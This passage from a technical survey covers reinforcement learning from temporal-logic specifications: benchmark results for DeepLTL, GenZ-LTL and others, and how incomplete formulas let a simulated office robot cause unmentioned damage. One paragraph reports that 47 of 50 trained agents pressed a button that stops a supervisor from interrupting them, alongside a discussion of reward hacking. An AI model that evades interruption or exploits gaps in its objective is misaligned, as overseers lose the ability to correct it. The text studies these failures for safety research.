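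DeepLTL's scores also depend on how the tester chooses actions from the policy. In the letter grid, where the agent moves between cells marked with letters, Jackermeier and Abate report success rates of 97 to 100 per cent. Guo and colleagues measured 81 to 91 per cent on four of the same five formulas. Jackermeier and Abate drew each action at random from the policy's probabilities, while Guo and colleagues always took the most probable action. When Guo and colleagues drew actions at random instead, DeepLTL succeeded more often but broke more safety rules. A designer should test a policy the way the robot will run it.

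### Familiar and unfamiliar formulas

The broadest comparison uses SpecRLBench, which Guo and colleagues released in April 2026. Its 19 environment variants are built on the letter grid, the coloured regions and a robot arm with coloured regions around it. In the variants with regions on the ground, the robot can be a point, a car or a four-legged "ant", and it can have distance scans or a camera. The regions in these variants can also move. Other variants limit how far the agent can see, or apply the formula to the whole arm as well as its gripper.

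The researchers trained each of the five methods five times, for 15 million steps each time, with policy networks of the same size. They tested every trained policy on 100 runs per formula. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, first on formulas like those in training and then on unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured regions | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59, then 1 | 58, then 4 | 37, then 0 |
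| GCRL-LTL | 76, then 66 | 85, then 63 | 90, then 82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 91, then 79 | 92, then 69 | 96, then 75 |
| DeepLTL | 83, then 70 | 84, then 71 | 98, then 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98, then 94 | 98, then 96 | 100, then 100 |

"Unfamiliar" mostly means longer here. The familiar formulas have two or three targets each, 2.6 on average, and the unfamiliar ones have five. They use the same propositions and the same operators. A typical unfamiliar formula is

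(not b) U ((c or d) and ((not e) U (f and F (g and ((not h) U (i and F l)))))).

Longer tasks are harder even for an agent that interprets them perfectly. If DeepLTL reached every target in the letter grid with the same probability, its 83 per cent on familiar formulas would imply 0.83^(5/2.6), or 70 per cent, on the unfamiliar ones, which is what it scored. The same calculation predicts 36 per cent for LTL2Action, which scored 1 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute the general decline to formulas that the learned descriptions fail to capture. That explanation fits LTL2Action, and also RAD-embeddings in the coloured regions, where length alone would predict 85 per cent instead of 69. Length alone could account for DeepLTL's decline in both environments.

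The researchers also calculated the shortest routes in the letter grid, and every method took longer ones on formulas with things to avoid. Success fell and violations rose when the robot was harder to control, when it had a camera instead of distance scans, and when the regions moved. In the earlier GenZ-LTL tests, replacing the point robot with the ant cut DeepLTL's success on the four shorter formulas from 91 to 9 per cent, while GenZ-LTL still reached 95 per cent. Both methods kept the small networks designed for the point robot, and a fall ended the run, so DeepLTL had trouble learning to walk.

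### Endless tasks and several robots

For endless tasks, SpecRLBench compares only the three methods that can handle them. Every formula includes a condition such as G (not (yellow or magenta)), and the table gives the percentage of runs that violated it.

| Environment and task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, response | 47 | 21 | 1 |
| Letter grid, recurrence | 56 | 37 | 3 |
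| Coloured regions, response | 44 | 32 | 5 |
| Coloured regions, recurrence | 46 | 34 | 4 |
| Coloured regions, persistence | 23 | 17 | 4 |
| Robot arm, response | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Robot arm, recurrence | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Robot arm, persistence | 18 | 3 | 0 |

GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use a threshold to decide what to avoid, and a threshold that suits one formula may not suit another. GenZ-LTL's hard constraint needs no threshold, which is probably the main reason for its low violation rates. These rates apply only to runs of the length tested. If the risk per step is constant, doubling the length of a run raises a violation rate of 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

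Guo and colleagues also gave a single formula to a team of robots in the coloured regions. They reused policies trained on a single robot, and a central program followed the automaton and assigned each robot its next subgoal. They reported the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| Team task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot has its own task | 60 | 63 | 80 |
| The robots must be in the same colour together | 44 | 51 | 69 |
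| A mixture of both | 63 | 57 | 80 |

On endless team tasks, GenZ-LTL broke a safety condition in 6 to 8 per cent of runs, GCRL-LTL in 25 to 27 per cent and DeepLTL in 17 to 48 per cent. The central program always took the shortest path through the automaton, which may not be the best way to divide the work. The robots also could not communicate, so none could delay its arrival until another was ready. The tests ignored collisions between robots, so robots that succeeded in them might still collide in a real office.

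### How far the benchmark results carry over

SpecRLBench and GenZ-LTL have the same four authors, and SpecRLBench's environments suit GenZ-LTL. GenZ-LTL can merge scans because the robot detects every colour with the same kind of sensor. An office robot might recognise a puddle with a camera, the desk from a map and the parcel from a scale in its tray, and no simple rule merges these readings. Guo and colleagues suggest that image-recognition software could first mark which parts of a scene to reach and which to avoid, but they did not test this.

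A policy that does not look ahead can also usually recover in these environments. A robot that goes to the wrong blue region usually just takes some extra steps, whereas a locked door or a dropped parcel could end the task. The robot arm only has to reach regions and never grasps anything. The simulator supplies correct labels at every step, so SpecRLBench does not measure how well these policies work with noisy detectors. The comparison is good evidence about which descriptions of a formula generalise, but provides little evidence about how often a physical robot would succeed.

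### Learning without the automaton

The methods so far in this section all need a formula that a program can progress or translate into an automaton. The method in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) needs only a judge, a program that determines whether and how often a completed run satisfied the specification.

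The method has two networks. The predictor reads the whole run so far and estimates the probability that the run will satisfy the specification at some later step. The actor chooses actions using the current state and the predictor's internal features, which are the numbers the predictor uses to compute its estimate. Training alternates between the two networks. The agent collects a batch of runs, the actor learns from their total rewards, and the predictor learns from their outcomes.

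The predictor can replace the automaton because progress through the task changes the chance of success. Suppose that from the corridor, the office robot's current policy completes the delivery 90 per cent of the time if the robot has fetched the parcel and 60 per cent if it has not. A sufficiently accurate predictor must give different outputs in the two cases, so its features must encode whether the robot has fetched the parcel.

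Brozovich and colleagues prove that an actor with these features can match the best policy that uses the full history. The proof assumes that, in every environment state, the success probabilities of any two automaton states differ by more than four times the predictor's error. This assumption can fail in simple tasks. Suppose the robot has to collect a parcel and the mail, already has one of them, and is halfway between the two pickup points. Its chance of success may be the same whichever item it has, although the direction it has to drive is different. Early in training, when almost no run succeeds, all the probabilities are close to zero and the predictor has little to learn from.

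In practice, the features contained more information than the proof requires. A simple classifier could predict the true automaton state from them with over 99 per cent accuracy on two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, and 94 per cent on a counting task.

On the harder of the two robot tasks, an endless patrol with a response condition and two things to avoid, Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091. Of the two baselines, which both had the automaton, CyclER earned 0.072 by rewarding progress along the automaton's paths, and LCER earned 0.057 using counterfactual updates. The baselines' results varied widely over the five training runs, by 0.022 and 0.033 respectively, so the lead over CyclER is not conclusive. Actor-Predictor learned most slowly because it received no intermediate rewards.

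In the counting task, the agent has to complete errand a some number of times and then errand b the same number of times, and it earns more reward for higher counts. No finite automaton can express this task. Actor-Predictor learned to do each errand nine times in four of five training runs and only once in the fifth. CyclER, with a 137-state automaton that could count to 15, reached two, and standard RL algorithms reached about one.

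However, the predictor does not fully explain this result. Brozovich and colleagues also weighted each run by e^(βR), where R is its reward, so that rare successful runs had much more influence. With β = 10 the method averaged 7.4 errands of each kind, but with β = 1 it averaged 1.0, no better than the standard algorithms. The baselines did not use this weighting, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done with it.

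Unlike DeepLTL, Actor-Predictor requires the designer to train a new actor for each formula. To test transfer, the researchers trained both networks on a patrol of three landmarks in a fixed order, then froze the predictor and trained a new actor on a patrol of two of those landmarks with a second robot to avoid. The new actor reached a reward of 0.098, compared with 0.108 when both networks learned the second task from scratch. The predictor's features were therefore useful for a related formula, and freezing the predictor saved memory.

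### New propositions

A new formula can combine only the propositions that already exist. DeepLTL and the 2026 method of Jackermeier and colleagues both assume a known labelling function. The 2026 method, which gives the policy a sequence of short logical conditions, also learns a separate vector for each proposition during training. If the designer later adds "the robot is blocking the call button", the policy has no vector for it.

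GenZ-LTL is a partial exception, because its policy never receives the names of the propositions. Guo and colleagues trained it with four colours and then tested it with more. It succeeded in 96 per cent of runs with the original four, 94 with six, 91 with eight and 93 with ten. The robot detected each new colour with the same kind of scan as the old ones. A proposition about something else, such as the robot's speed, would need a different sensor reading, which Guo and colleagues call an open challenge. Their SpecRLBench paper also lists adapting to unseen propositions as an unsolved problem. Jackermeier and colleagues mention recent work on propositions with parameters, which could let one trained policy cover a family of conditions.

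Each new formula must also be complete when the designer provides it. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* describes LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL as methods for "fixed, well-defined specifications", and Guo and colleagues leave it to the user to ensure that the specification is well designed. With GenZ-LTL, an omission also changes what the policy can detect. If the designer writes F (p and F d) and forgets the wet floor, the program leaves it out of the "avoid" scan, and the robot may drive through water that its sensors have picked up.

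## What the formula leaves out: the requirement of a complete specification

A few test traces would reveal that the designer forgot to include the wet floor in the formula. But a designer can write exactly the formula they had in mind and still get a robot that does damage, because training ignores anything the formula does not cover. Only a complete specification prevents this, one that settles in advance every difference between behaviours that the designer cares about.

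### What the designer must settle in advance

Each step of the usual conversion, from translating the formula to running the RL algorithm, needs at least one decision from the designer.

| Decision | Step that forces it | For the office robot |
|---|---|---|
| Which propositions exist | Translation, because the automaton reads only combinations of these propositions | pickup, desk, wet floor |
| The whole formula | Translation, because each automaton state stands for what remains of the formula | fetch, then deliver, and stay dry until then |
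| When each proposition is true | Combination with the environment, because every move needs a label | how close counts as "at the desk" |
| What to give up if requirements conflict | Attaching rewards, because failed runs get a number too | stay dry or fetch the mop |
| How much speed matters | Running the algorithm, which needs a discount factor or a time limit | γ = 0.9 |

The formula must specify the whole task because the value of an action depends on what the robot has to do afterward. Just after the pickup, the robot's expected reward is 0.729 only if the task ends at the desk. If the designer later decides that the parcel must go on to the charger, that value is wrong, and the robot may have fetched the wrong parcel. Policies that accept new formulas after training still need the complete formula before the robot sets off.

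If the designer doesn't decide what to sacrifice, the method of converting the formula into a reward determines it. With the mop in the middle of the puddle, an automaton reward leaves the robot indifferent, a robustness reward sends it part of the way in, and a finite penalty for getting wet sends it all the way. Alur and colleagues mention work on lexicographic objectives, which rank the requirements by importance. The designer has to supply that ranking in advance as well.

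Most research assumes these decisions have already been made. According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), much of the literature assumes that someone has supplied the formula and that the agent can observe its propositions, and many methods that drop one assumption keep the other. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume in their tutorial that a program can evaluate every proposition in every state, because otherwise nobody could interpret the specification.

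### Runs with the same trace

A formula applies to the trace, not the run itself, so anything the labelling function drops cannot affect the result. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) therefore calls labels "the only channel" through which a formula can refer to events in the environment.

Therefore, if two runs have the same trace, every formula built from the same propositions is true of both or false of both. The automaton also passes through the same states on both runs, so an automaton reward is the same at every step. Similarly, if two policies produce each trace with the same probability, they have the same probability of satisfying any such formula.

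Suppose the office robot picks up the parcel on its third move and reaches the desk on its seventh. On the fifth move it either brushes past a vase or knocks it over. Both runs have the trace

{ }, { }, { }, {p}, { }, { }, { }, {d},

because no proposition covers the vase. No formula written with p, d and w can separate them, however long or clever it is. The designer needs a new proposition and a way to detect when it is true.

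Sometimes two traces differ but the formula is true of both, as when one run crosses the wet floor after delivery and the other does not. This gap is easier to close, because the designer can add a clause about w without changing the labelling function.

When two behaviours satisfy a formula equally well, something outside the formula decides between them. Bacchiani measured this in an office grid where agents had to collect coffee and mail in either order and then go to the office. Across three reward schemes with 50 training runs each, every agent satisfied the formula with certainty and earned the same return. About half the agents collected the coffee first and the rest collected the mail first, with no clear difference between the schemes, so the order was a matter of chance.

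The reward scheme did matter in another of Bacchiani's experiments. On the Frozen Lake grid, two paths of eight moves lead to the goal without touching a hole. One crosses an "activation" square, which requires the agent to visit a "reset" square later, and the other avoids both squares. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula avoided the activation square 24 percentage points more often than comparable agents did on average. Agents with potential-based shaping avoided it 17 points less often. Since this kind of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, the difference came from how the agents learned. A designer who preferred one of the two paths would have had to state that preference in the formula.

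### A vase on the short route

Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot receives a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

In the office, suppose the vase stands on the robot's seven-move route, and a route around it takes 11 moves. Neither route touches the wet floor, so both satisfy the parcel formula. With a reward of 1 on delivery and γ = 0.9, the short route has a discounted return of 0.9⁶ = 0.531 and the long one 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, so the robot learns to take the short route and break the vase.

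A higher discount factor narrows the gap, but the short route stays ahead for any γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.941 and the longer one 0.904. With a fixed horizon, where the agent receives its reward at the same step however early it arrives, both routes are worth the same, so the vase survives only if the agent happens to choose the longer route.

Even a small risk on each move breaks that tie. If every move carries a 0.1 per cent risk of skidding into the puddle, the satisfaction probability is 0.999⁷ = 0.993 for the short route and 0.999¹¹ = 0.989 for the long one. A perfect learner would then break the vase to gain 0.4 percentage points, even if it gave speed no weight. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

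The designer can respond by adding a proposition v for "the robot knocks over the vase":

(not (w or v)) U (p and ((not (w or v)) U d)).

The automaton keeps its four states, and v now leads to "failed", as w does. After retraining, the short route earns 0 and the long one earns 0.349, so the robot takes the long one. The repair depends on the detector for v working correctly.

The formula also rules out less than it seems to. The robot can knock a vase off the desk as it arrives without violating the formula, just as with a puddle there. Suppose the 11-move route runs over the cable of a colleague's laptop, while a 15-move route avoids both the cable and the vase. The 15-move route is worth 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229, less than the shorter one, so the robot pulls out the cable. Each repair rules out the fastest objectionable route, and the robot then takes the fastest one left. In practice, the designer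 learns about an omission when the robot exploits it.

Amodei and colleagues ask what happens if there are "many different kinds of 'vase'", such as an electrical socket the robot could short out or a wall it could damage. A single proposition for "the robot causes damage" would keep the formula short, but someone would still have to write or train a detector that recognises every kind of damage. This would move the list from the formula to the labelling function, where a reader is less likely to look at it.

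A blanket ban on breaking vases can be wrong too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a robot that moves boxes under a time limit and cannot finish without knocking over the vase. In one variation, the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, so nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. A complete formula would need a proposition for each circumstance that changes whether the robot should break the vase.

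### How much an omission can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an incomplete objective does serious harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine maximises an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

They prove that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value. If one of them were any higher, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final.

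Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. No value can fall below 0, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the others at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can at first rise to 20, when all four values are 5, so someone who checked the results early would see an improvement. At the end, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, the others are 0, and the total is 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

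The loss is not always large. Roughly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it can exceed any limit if a missing attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for it. The damage a robot can do to a vase is limited, but a person who slips on the water can come to much greater harm.

This result does not transfer directly to the parcel formula, because it assumes an objective that can always go higher. A delivery is either complete or not, and once the robot is at the desk, it gains nothing by using up more of the office. This is an advantage of formulas for tasks that end, but some ways of converting formulas to rewards lose this advantage. Discounting gives the robot more reward for each step it saves, and on an endless patrol, a fixed reward for each completed round gives it a reason to do as many rounds as it can, whatever is in the way.

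### What tests can show

According to Alur and colleagues, one advantage of logical specifications is that anyone can check separately whether a trained policy satisfies them. The bound for the patrol robot's 300 test shifts also applies to deliveries. After 300 runs without a violation, we can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent, because a policy that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. At that rate, a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day could still fail about once every five days. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

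The calculation covers only violations of the formula as written. If the formula does not mention the vase, a robot that knocks it over on all 300 runs, with someone putting it back each time, still passes with no violations. The test also usually uses the same labelling function as training, so it repeats that function's mistakes. If the detector misses the part of the puddle under the desk, the robot learns to drive through that part and the test records no violation.

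A person watching the runs would notice the vase on the first one. If an observer told to report anything objectionable watches 300 runs and reports nothing, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on how often behaviour the observer would object to occurs. This is more useful than 300 satisfied formulas, and it requires no propositions. But it covers only the test conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot learns to move boxes in a room without obstacles, and the vase appears only after deployment.

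A robot can also behave well by accident. Suppose the vase first stands in a corner, away from the short route. A robot trained on the original formula leaves it alone, and so does one trained on the formula that mentions v. The designer has no sign that the original formula is incomplete until somebody moves the vase onto that route. Bacchiani proves more generally that a policy that satisfies a formula with certainty is also optimal for any weaker formula that follows from it, provided the agent's reward depends only on whether it satisfies the formula.

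The same theorem undermines the experiment of deleting a clause, retraining and comparing the two robots, because any difference between them may only reflect how a tie was broken. Bacchiani searched 173 published specifications for places to weaken the formula for such a comparison. Preliminary checks reduced the 4,526 candidates to 631, mostly because different changes often produced the same formula.

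Bacchiani concludes that a policy that satisfies its specification "has passed a test, not an assurance argument". To make an assurance argument, the designer also needs reasons to believe that the specification covers what matters, which must come from knowledge of the office and the people in it.

### Who makes the objection

The objection that nobody can write a complete specification comes mainly from researchers who want agents to learn what people want, and they usually direct it at hand-written rewards. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) argues that in realistic settings a hard-coded reward will be "at best, a rough proxy for what we actually want". It gives the example of a virtual assistant that receives an unwise instruction. A human assistant would ask for confirmation or refuse, but nobody can list in advance all the situations that call for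 this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a complete specification of someone's preferences "impractical, if not impossible".

Research on assistance games assumes that the assistant starts without a complete specification. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a version in which the human knows something about the state of the world that the assistant does not, and the assistant must act on what it can infer from the human's actions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes another version, in which the agent starts work before it learns its true objective, like a restaurant that prepares for customers who have not yet ordered.

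These general arguments apply to temporal logic because a formula is also an objective that the designer fixes before the agent acts. Researchers who work with temporal logic accept part of this criticism, and *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* describes overly coarse formulas and labelling functions as common problems. But its repairs start from tasks that the agent fails to learn, so they would not help with the robot that breaks the vase, which has learned its task perfectly.

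Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the fullest account of why specifications are incomplete, drawing on the economics and law of contracts. The ideal contract in that field is a complete contingent contract, which states the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long held that people can rarely write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Most of the reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list for incomplete contracts have a counterpart in temporal logic specifications.

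| Reason a contract is incomplete | Counterpart for the office robot |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the circumstance | The designer never considered the vase |
| Covering it would cost too much | The office holds 200 breakable objects, and each needs a detector |
| No court could verify it | No sensor can tell whether the robot startled a visitor |
| The parties plan to settle it later | The company is about to refurnish the office |

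Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so better engineering alone will not remove them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument about language models, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also links reward design to contract theory.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill in what the text omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring a person to carry boxes for a fixed sum per box, under an agreement that does not mention vases. When a vase appears, the person walks around it. They know they could lose money, their job or their reputation if they broke it, and they would feel bad about it. A robot under the same agreement has none of this background, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield believe that any robust solution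 will have to give it access to some.

Contract theory also offers practical advice, but it helps less with robots than with people. If an employer can measure only part of a job, strong incentives for that part draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. For the office robot, speed is easy to measure and care is not, which suggests using a fixed horizon instead of discounting. This is a sensible precaution, but it only makes the short route and the longer one equally rewarding. A teacher on a fixed salary may still want the pupils to learn, but nothing besides the reward would lead the robot to take more care.

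### How good the replies are

A supporter of temporal logic can correctly reply that hand-written rewards have the same gap. The vase example was originally an argument about rewards. For things the designer does remember, a formula is often easier to get right than a reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for delivery, with a penalty c for breaking the vase, which happens on the fifth move of the short route. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.531 − 0.656c, so the robot takes the 11-move route around the vase only if c is above 0.28. If that route takes 15 moves, c has to be above 0.46. Littman and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose a meaningful penalty for a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. The formula with v needs no penalty and doesn't have to be adjusted when the route gets longer.

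Bacchiani's experiments include a clear case of this advantage. In one small test environment, the original reward favours pressing a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting the agent. Of 50 agents trained on that reward, 47 pressed the button. Bacchiani then trained 100 agents on a formula that required them to reach the goal and never press the button, and none pressed it. But the people who built the environment had included the button as a trap, so Bacchiani knew what to forbid. The experiment therefore confirms only the undisputed point that a formula controls the behaviour it mentions.

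Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "reward hacking". Li and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that temporal logic prevents it. By this they mean that a higher reward should always reflect better satisfaction of the specification. Robustness ties the reward for each run to the formula, but reward hacking in the sense of Amodei and colleagues is still possible, because the formula may not match what the designer wanted.

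Reviewing a formula before training a robot on it is also worthwhile, but review is weakest at catching omissions. An incomplete specification permits bad behaviour, and participants in the experiment by Siu and colleagues were usually wrong about specifications that allowed a loss. In earlier research that they cite, students of the specification language Z interpreted 89 per cent of its symbols correctly but only 63 per cent of incomplete operations. The research they cite also found that computer scientists trained in Z fell back on informal reasoning when a specification referred to real things. A reader of the parcel formula who knows the office may likewise assume that the robot will steer around the furniture.

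Reviewers may find omissions more easily by reading the list of propositions than by reading the formula. The parcel task has three propositions, and only these can affect whether the robot succeeds. Someone who knows the office can look at "pickup, desk, wet floor" and ask about vases and cables without knowing any logic. A hand-written reward that adds up weighted distances has no such list, and a neural network that computes rewards from camera images gives reviewers even less to check. Nobody seems to have tested how many omissions people find by reading the list.

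Alur and colleagues treat the need to specify in advance as a benefit. In ordinary RL the agent discovers its rewards as it explores, but a program can read a formula before training starts and use its structure. The counterfactual updates for reward machines and the splitting of a task into subtasks both depend on knowing that structure in advance. Both can make a task learnable when standard methods fail.

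These methods need a fixed formula, but a fixed formula can still be incomplete. They work just as well on the parcel formula without v, where they help the robot find the route through the vase sooner. The argument is a reason to write the formula before training, but not a reason to think it will be complete. In their paper on SPECTRL, Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest more modestly that users could specify part of a task in the language and demonstrate the rest.

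### What is special to temporal logic

Most of the objection applies to any objective written down in advance. A few parts apply only to formulas, and some of these count in favour of formulas.

The most serious problem is that a formula treats all violations alike. Suppose the designer forbids a robot to touch the wet floor or bump into people. One route carries a 2 per cent risk of wet wheels, and another a 1 per cent risk of hitting someone. The policy with the highest satisfaction probability takes the second route, because it succeeds 99 per cent of the time instead of 98. A hand-written reward can make a collision count a hundred times as much as a wet wheel. To make that distinction with formulas, the designer has to rank the requirements or attach a separate reward to each, which brings back the weighting that the formula was supposed to avoid.

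The formula can also only forbid something or ignore it. Without v, the robot receives no penalty for breaking the vase, but adding v makes it take a detour of 50 moves to save the vase, even if the vase is cheap and the parcel is urgent. Some designers will want that, but those who would accept a small risk to the vase for a much faster delivery cannot express that preference in the formula.

A formula also does not generalise from examples. If a designer forbids breaking the vase, the formula does not protect the lamp beside it. A reward learned from people's judgements might generalise from vases to lamps, but it might also generalise in ways nobody wanted. Hand-written rewards have the same limitation as formulas, so this is a reason to consider learning from people.

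A long list of prohibitions need not make the automaton large. Violating any of them leads to the same "failed" state, so a parcel formula with 100 forbidden events still has a four-state automaton. Obligations can add many more states. If the robot must eventually put right whatever it knocks over, the automaton has to track which objects are still on the floor, and ten objects can multiply the number of states by 1,024. In both cases the detectors probably take more work than the automaton, since each new proposition needs one that works.

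How much the objection matters depends on where the robot works. Littman and colleagues recommend formulas because their meaning does not depend on the environment. "Stay dry until you reach the desk" means the same thing in every building, but whether it specifies the whole task depends on the building. In a fenced warehouse cell that contains only shelves and boxes, a designer can list everything the robot could damage, and a short formula may be complete. In an office, people bring in new objects every day, so a formula that was complete can become incomplete.

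## Working from an incomplete specification: inferring, asking, refining and combining

A designer who suspects that a formula omits part of the task can look for that part in how people do the task, in how they judge particular runs, in an existing reward or in the robot's failures. The designer can also keep the formula and add a second objective that covers some of what the formula omits.

| Remedy | What the designer supplies | What it can repair |
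|---|---|---|
| Infer a formula from demonstrations | propositions, possible rules, good runs | a rule that people follow but nobody wrote down |
| Ask about traces | propositions, yes-or-no verdicts | a case the designer had not considered |
| Learn the reward machine | propositions, a reward for each run | steps and their order, if the rewards already depend on them |
| Refine the formula automatically | a specification the agent fails to learn | vague regions, missing waypoints |
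| Combine it with another objective | a reward or a penalty | preferences of degree, some unforeseen damage |
| Treat the formula as evidence | the formula, the environment the designer had in mind | false confidence in new situations |

### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

People who carry parcels through an office walk around the vase without being told to, so a program watching them could learn a rule the designer forgot. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) give each candidate formula a prior probability and update it with every demonstration. Each candidate combines conditions that must always hold, subtasks the robot must complete, and constraints on the order of those subtasks. The designer supplies the propositions, the labelling function and the possible entries for each part, and the program estimates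 which entries belong in the formula. The method assumes that every demonstration is an acceptable run.

The update favours stricter formulas, because a run is less likely to satisfy many clauses by chance. If a demonstration satisfies two candidates, each extra clause doubles the likelihood of the stricter one. The prior includes each possible condition with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If one of these conditions is "the vase is intact", five demonstrations that leave the vase intact multiply its odds by 2⁵, to 128 to 1, or a probability of 99 per cent. The method has then recovered a rule that nobody stated, although somebody had to include it in the list of possible conditions.

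The program treats coincidences the same way. If "outside the kitchen" is also on the list and none of the five people had a reason to enter the kitchen, the program infers with equal confidence that the robot must stay out. This does no harm until the robot needs to go in, for example because somebody has left a parcel there.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that visited points of interest and avoided threats, and on people setting a dinner table. In a simulated task where only some of the visits had a fixed order, the true formula was among the five most probable candidates after ten or more demonstrations. For the table, a motion-capture system recorded 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces, some of which were stacked and so had to be placed in a fixed order. The inferred formulas shared over 90 per cent of their clauses with the true ones.

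With one of the priors, however, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to be placed before the spoon, as people had done in all but four of them. Under the settings used, one violation offset about four demonstrations that obeyed a rule, so the four violations offset only about 16 of the 67 that obeyed this one.

The fixed form of the candidates also excludes some tasks. A candidate can require the robot to stay dry throughout the run, but it cannot limit that requirement to the time before the robot delivers the parcel.

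The update also ignores the environment. If the forks are nearer than the spoons, people will usually pick up a fork first, whether or not there is a rule. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) use a model of the environment to estimate the probability of a specification, which should make it easier to tell a rule from a convenient habit. Their main technical contribution is a compact encoding that reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length.

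### Acting on several formulas at once

Inference usually leaves several plausible formulas, and the robot still has to act. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) proposes four criteria for choosing a behaviour in this situation. In all four, a run scores 1 on a formula it satisfies and −1 on one it violates.

Suppose the program gives probability 0.7 to the parcel formula and 0.3 to the version that also forbids breaking the vase. As before, the short route takes 7 moves and breaks the vase, and the detour takes 11.

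| Criterion | What the robot maximises | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | the score on the most probable formula | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | the sum of the scores | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum regret | the sum of the scores, weighted by probability | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | the weighted sum over the most probable formulas, which together need a probability of 1 − δ | 0.7 | 0.7 |

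When the scores tie, discounting makes the short route better, so the robot breaks the vase. Under minimum regret with γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.4 × 0.531 = 0.213 and the detour 0.349, so the robot takes the detour. It would do so for a detour of up to 15 moves.

A belief over two formulas therefore produces a graded preference, which a single formula cannot express. But the 0.3 is the probability that the designer cares about the vase, not the vase's value, so the agent takes the same detour for a cheap vase as for a priceless one if the probabilities are the same.

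*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) has a similar example with a fork, a bowl and a plate, again with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. To best fit the belief, the robot must place the plate, then the bowl, and must not place the fork.

The criteria differ most when the candidates conflict. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, two compatible formulas had probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and a third, incompatible with both, had 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfied the two improbable formulas and violated the probable one, while minimum regret did the reverse. Coverage makes sense if each formula comes from a different expert whose wishes count equally. Shah and colleagues recommend minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations.

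They also used a belief based on 30 demonstrations to train a robot arm to set the dinner table. The belief contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. The table shows the results of 20,000 simulated runs per criterion.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Runs that broke a rule | Different orders of placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
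| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true order constraints, so the robot broke a rule in half its runs. Adding two more formulas almost eliminated the problem, evidently because they contained the missing constraint, even though the true formula was still not among the three. This is encouraging for a designer who must keep the automaton small, but it works only if some candidate contains the missing rule, and no criterion can protect the vase if none of the 25 formulas mentions it.

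### Asking about traces

A designer who cannot write the right formula may still recognise a bad run. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such verdicts to narrow down a large set of candidates:

1. The designer labels ten traces as acceptable or not.
2. A program generates all formulas up to a certain size and keeps those that agree with the labels. The smallest becomes the current hypothesis.
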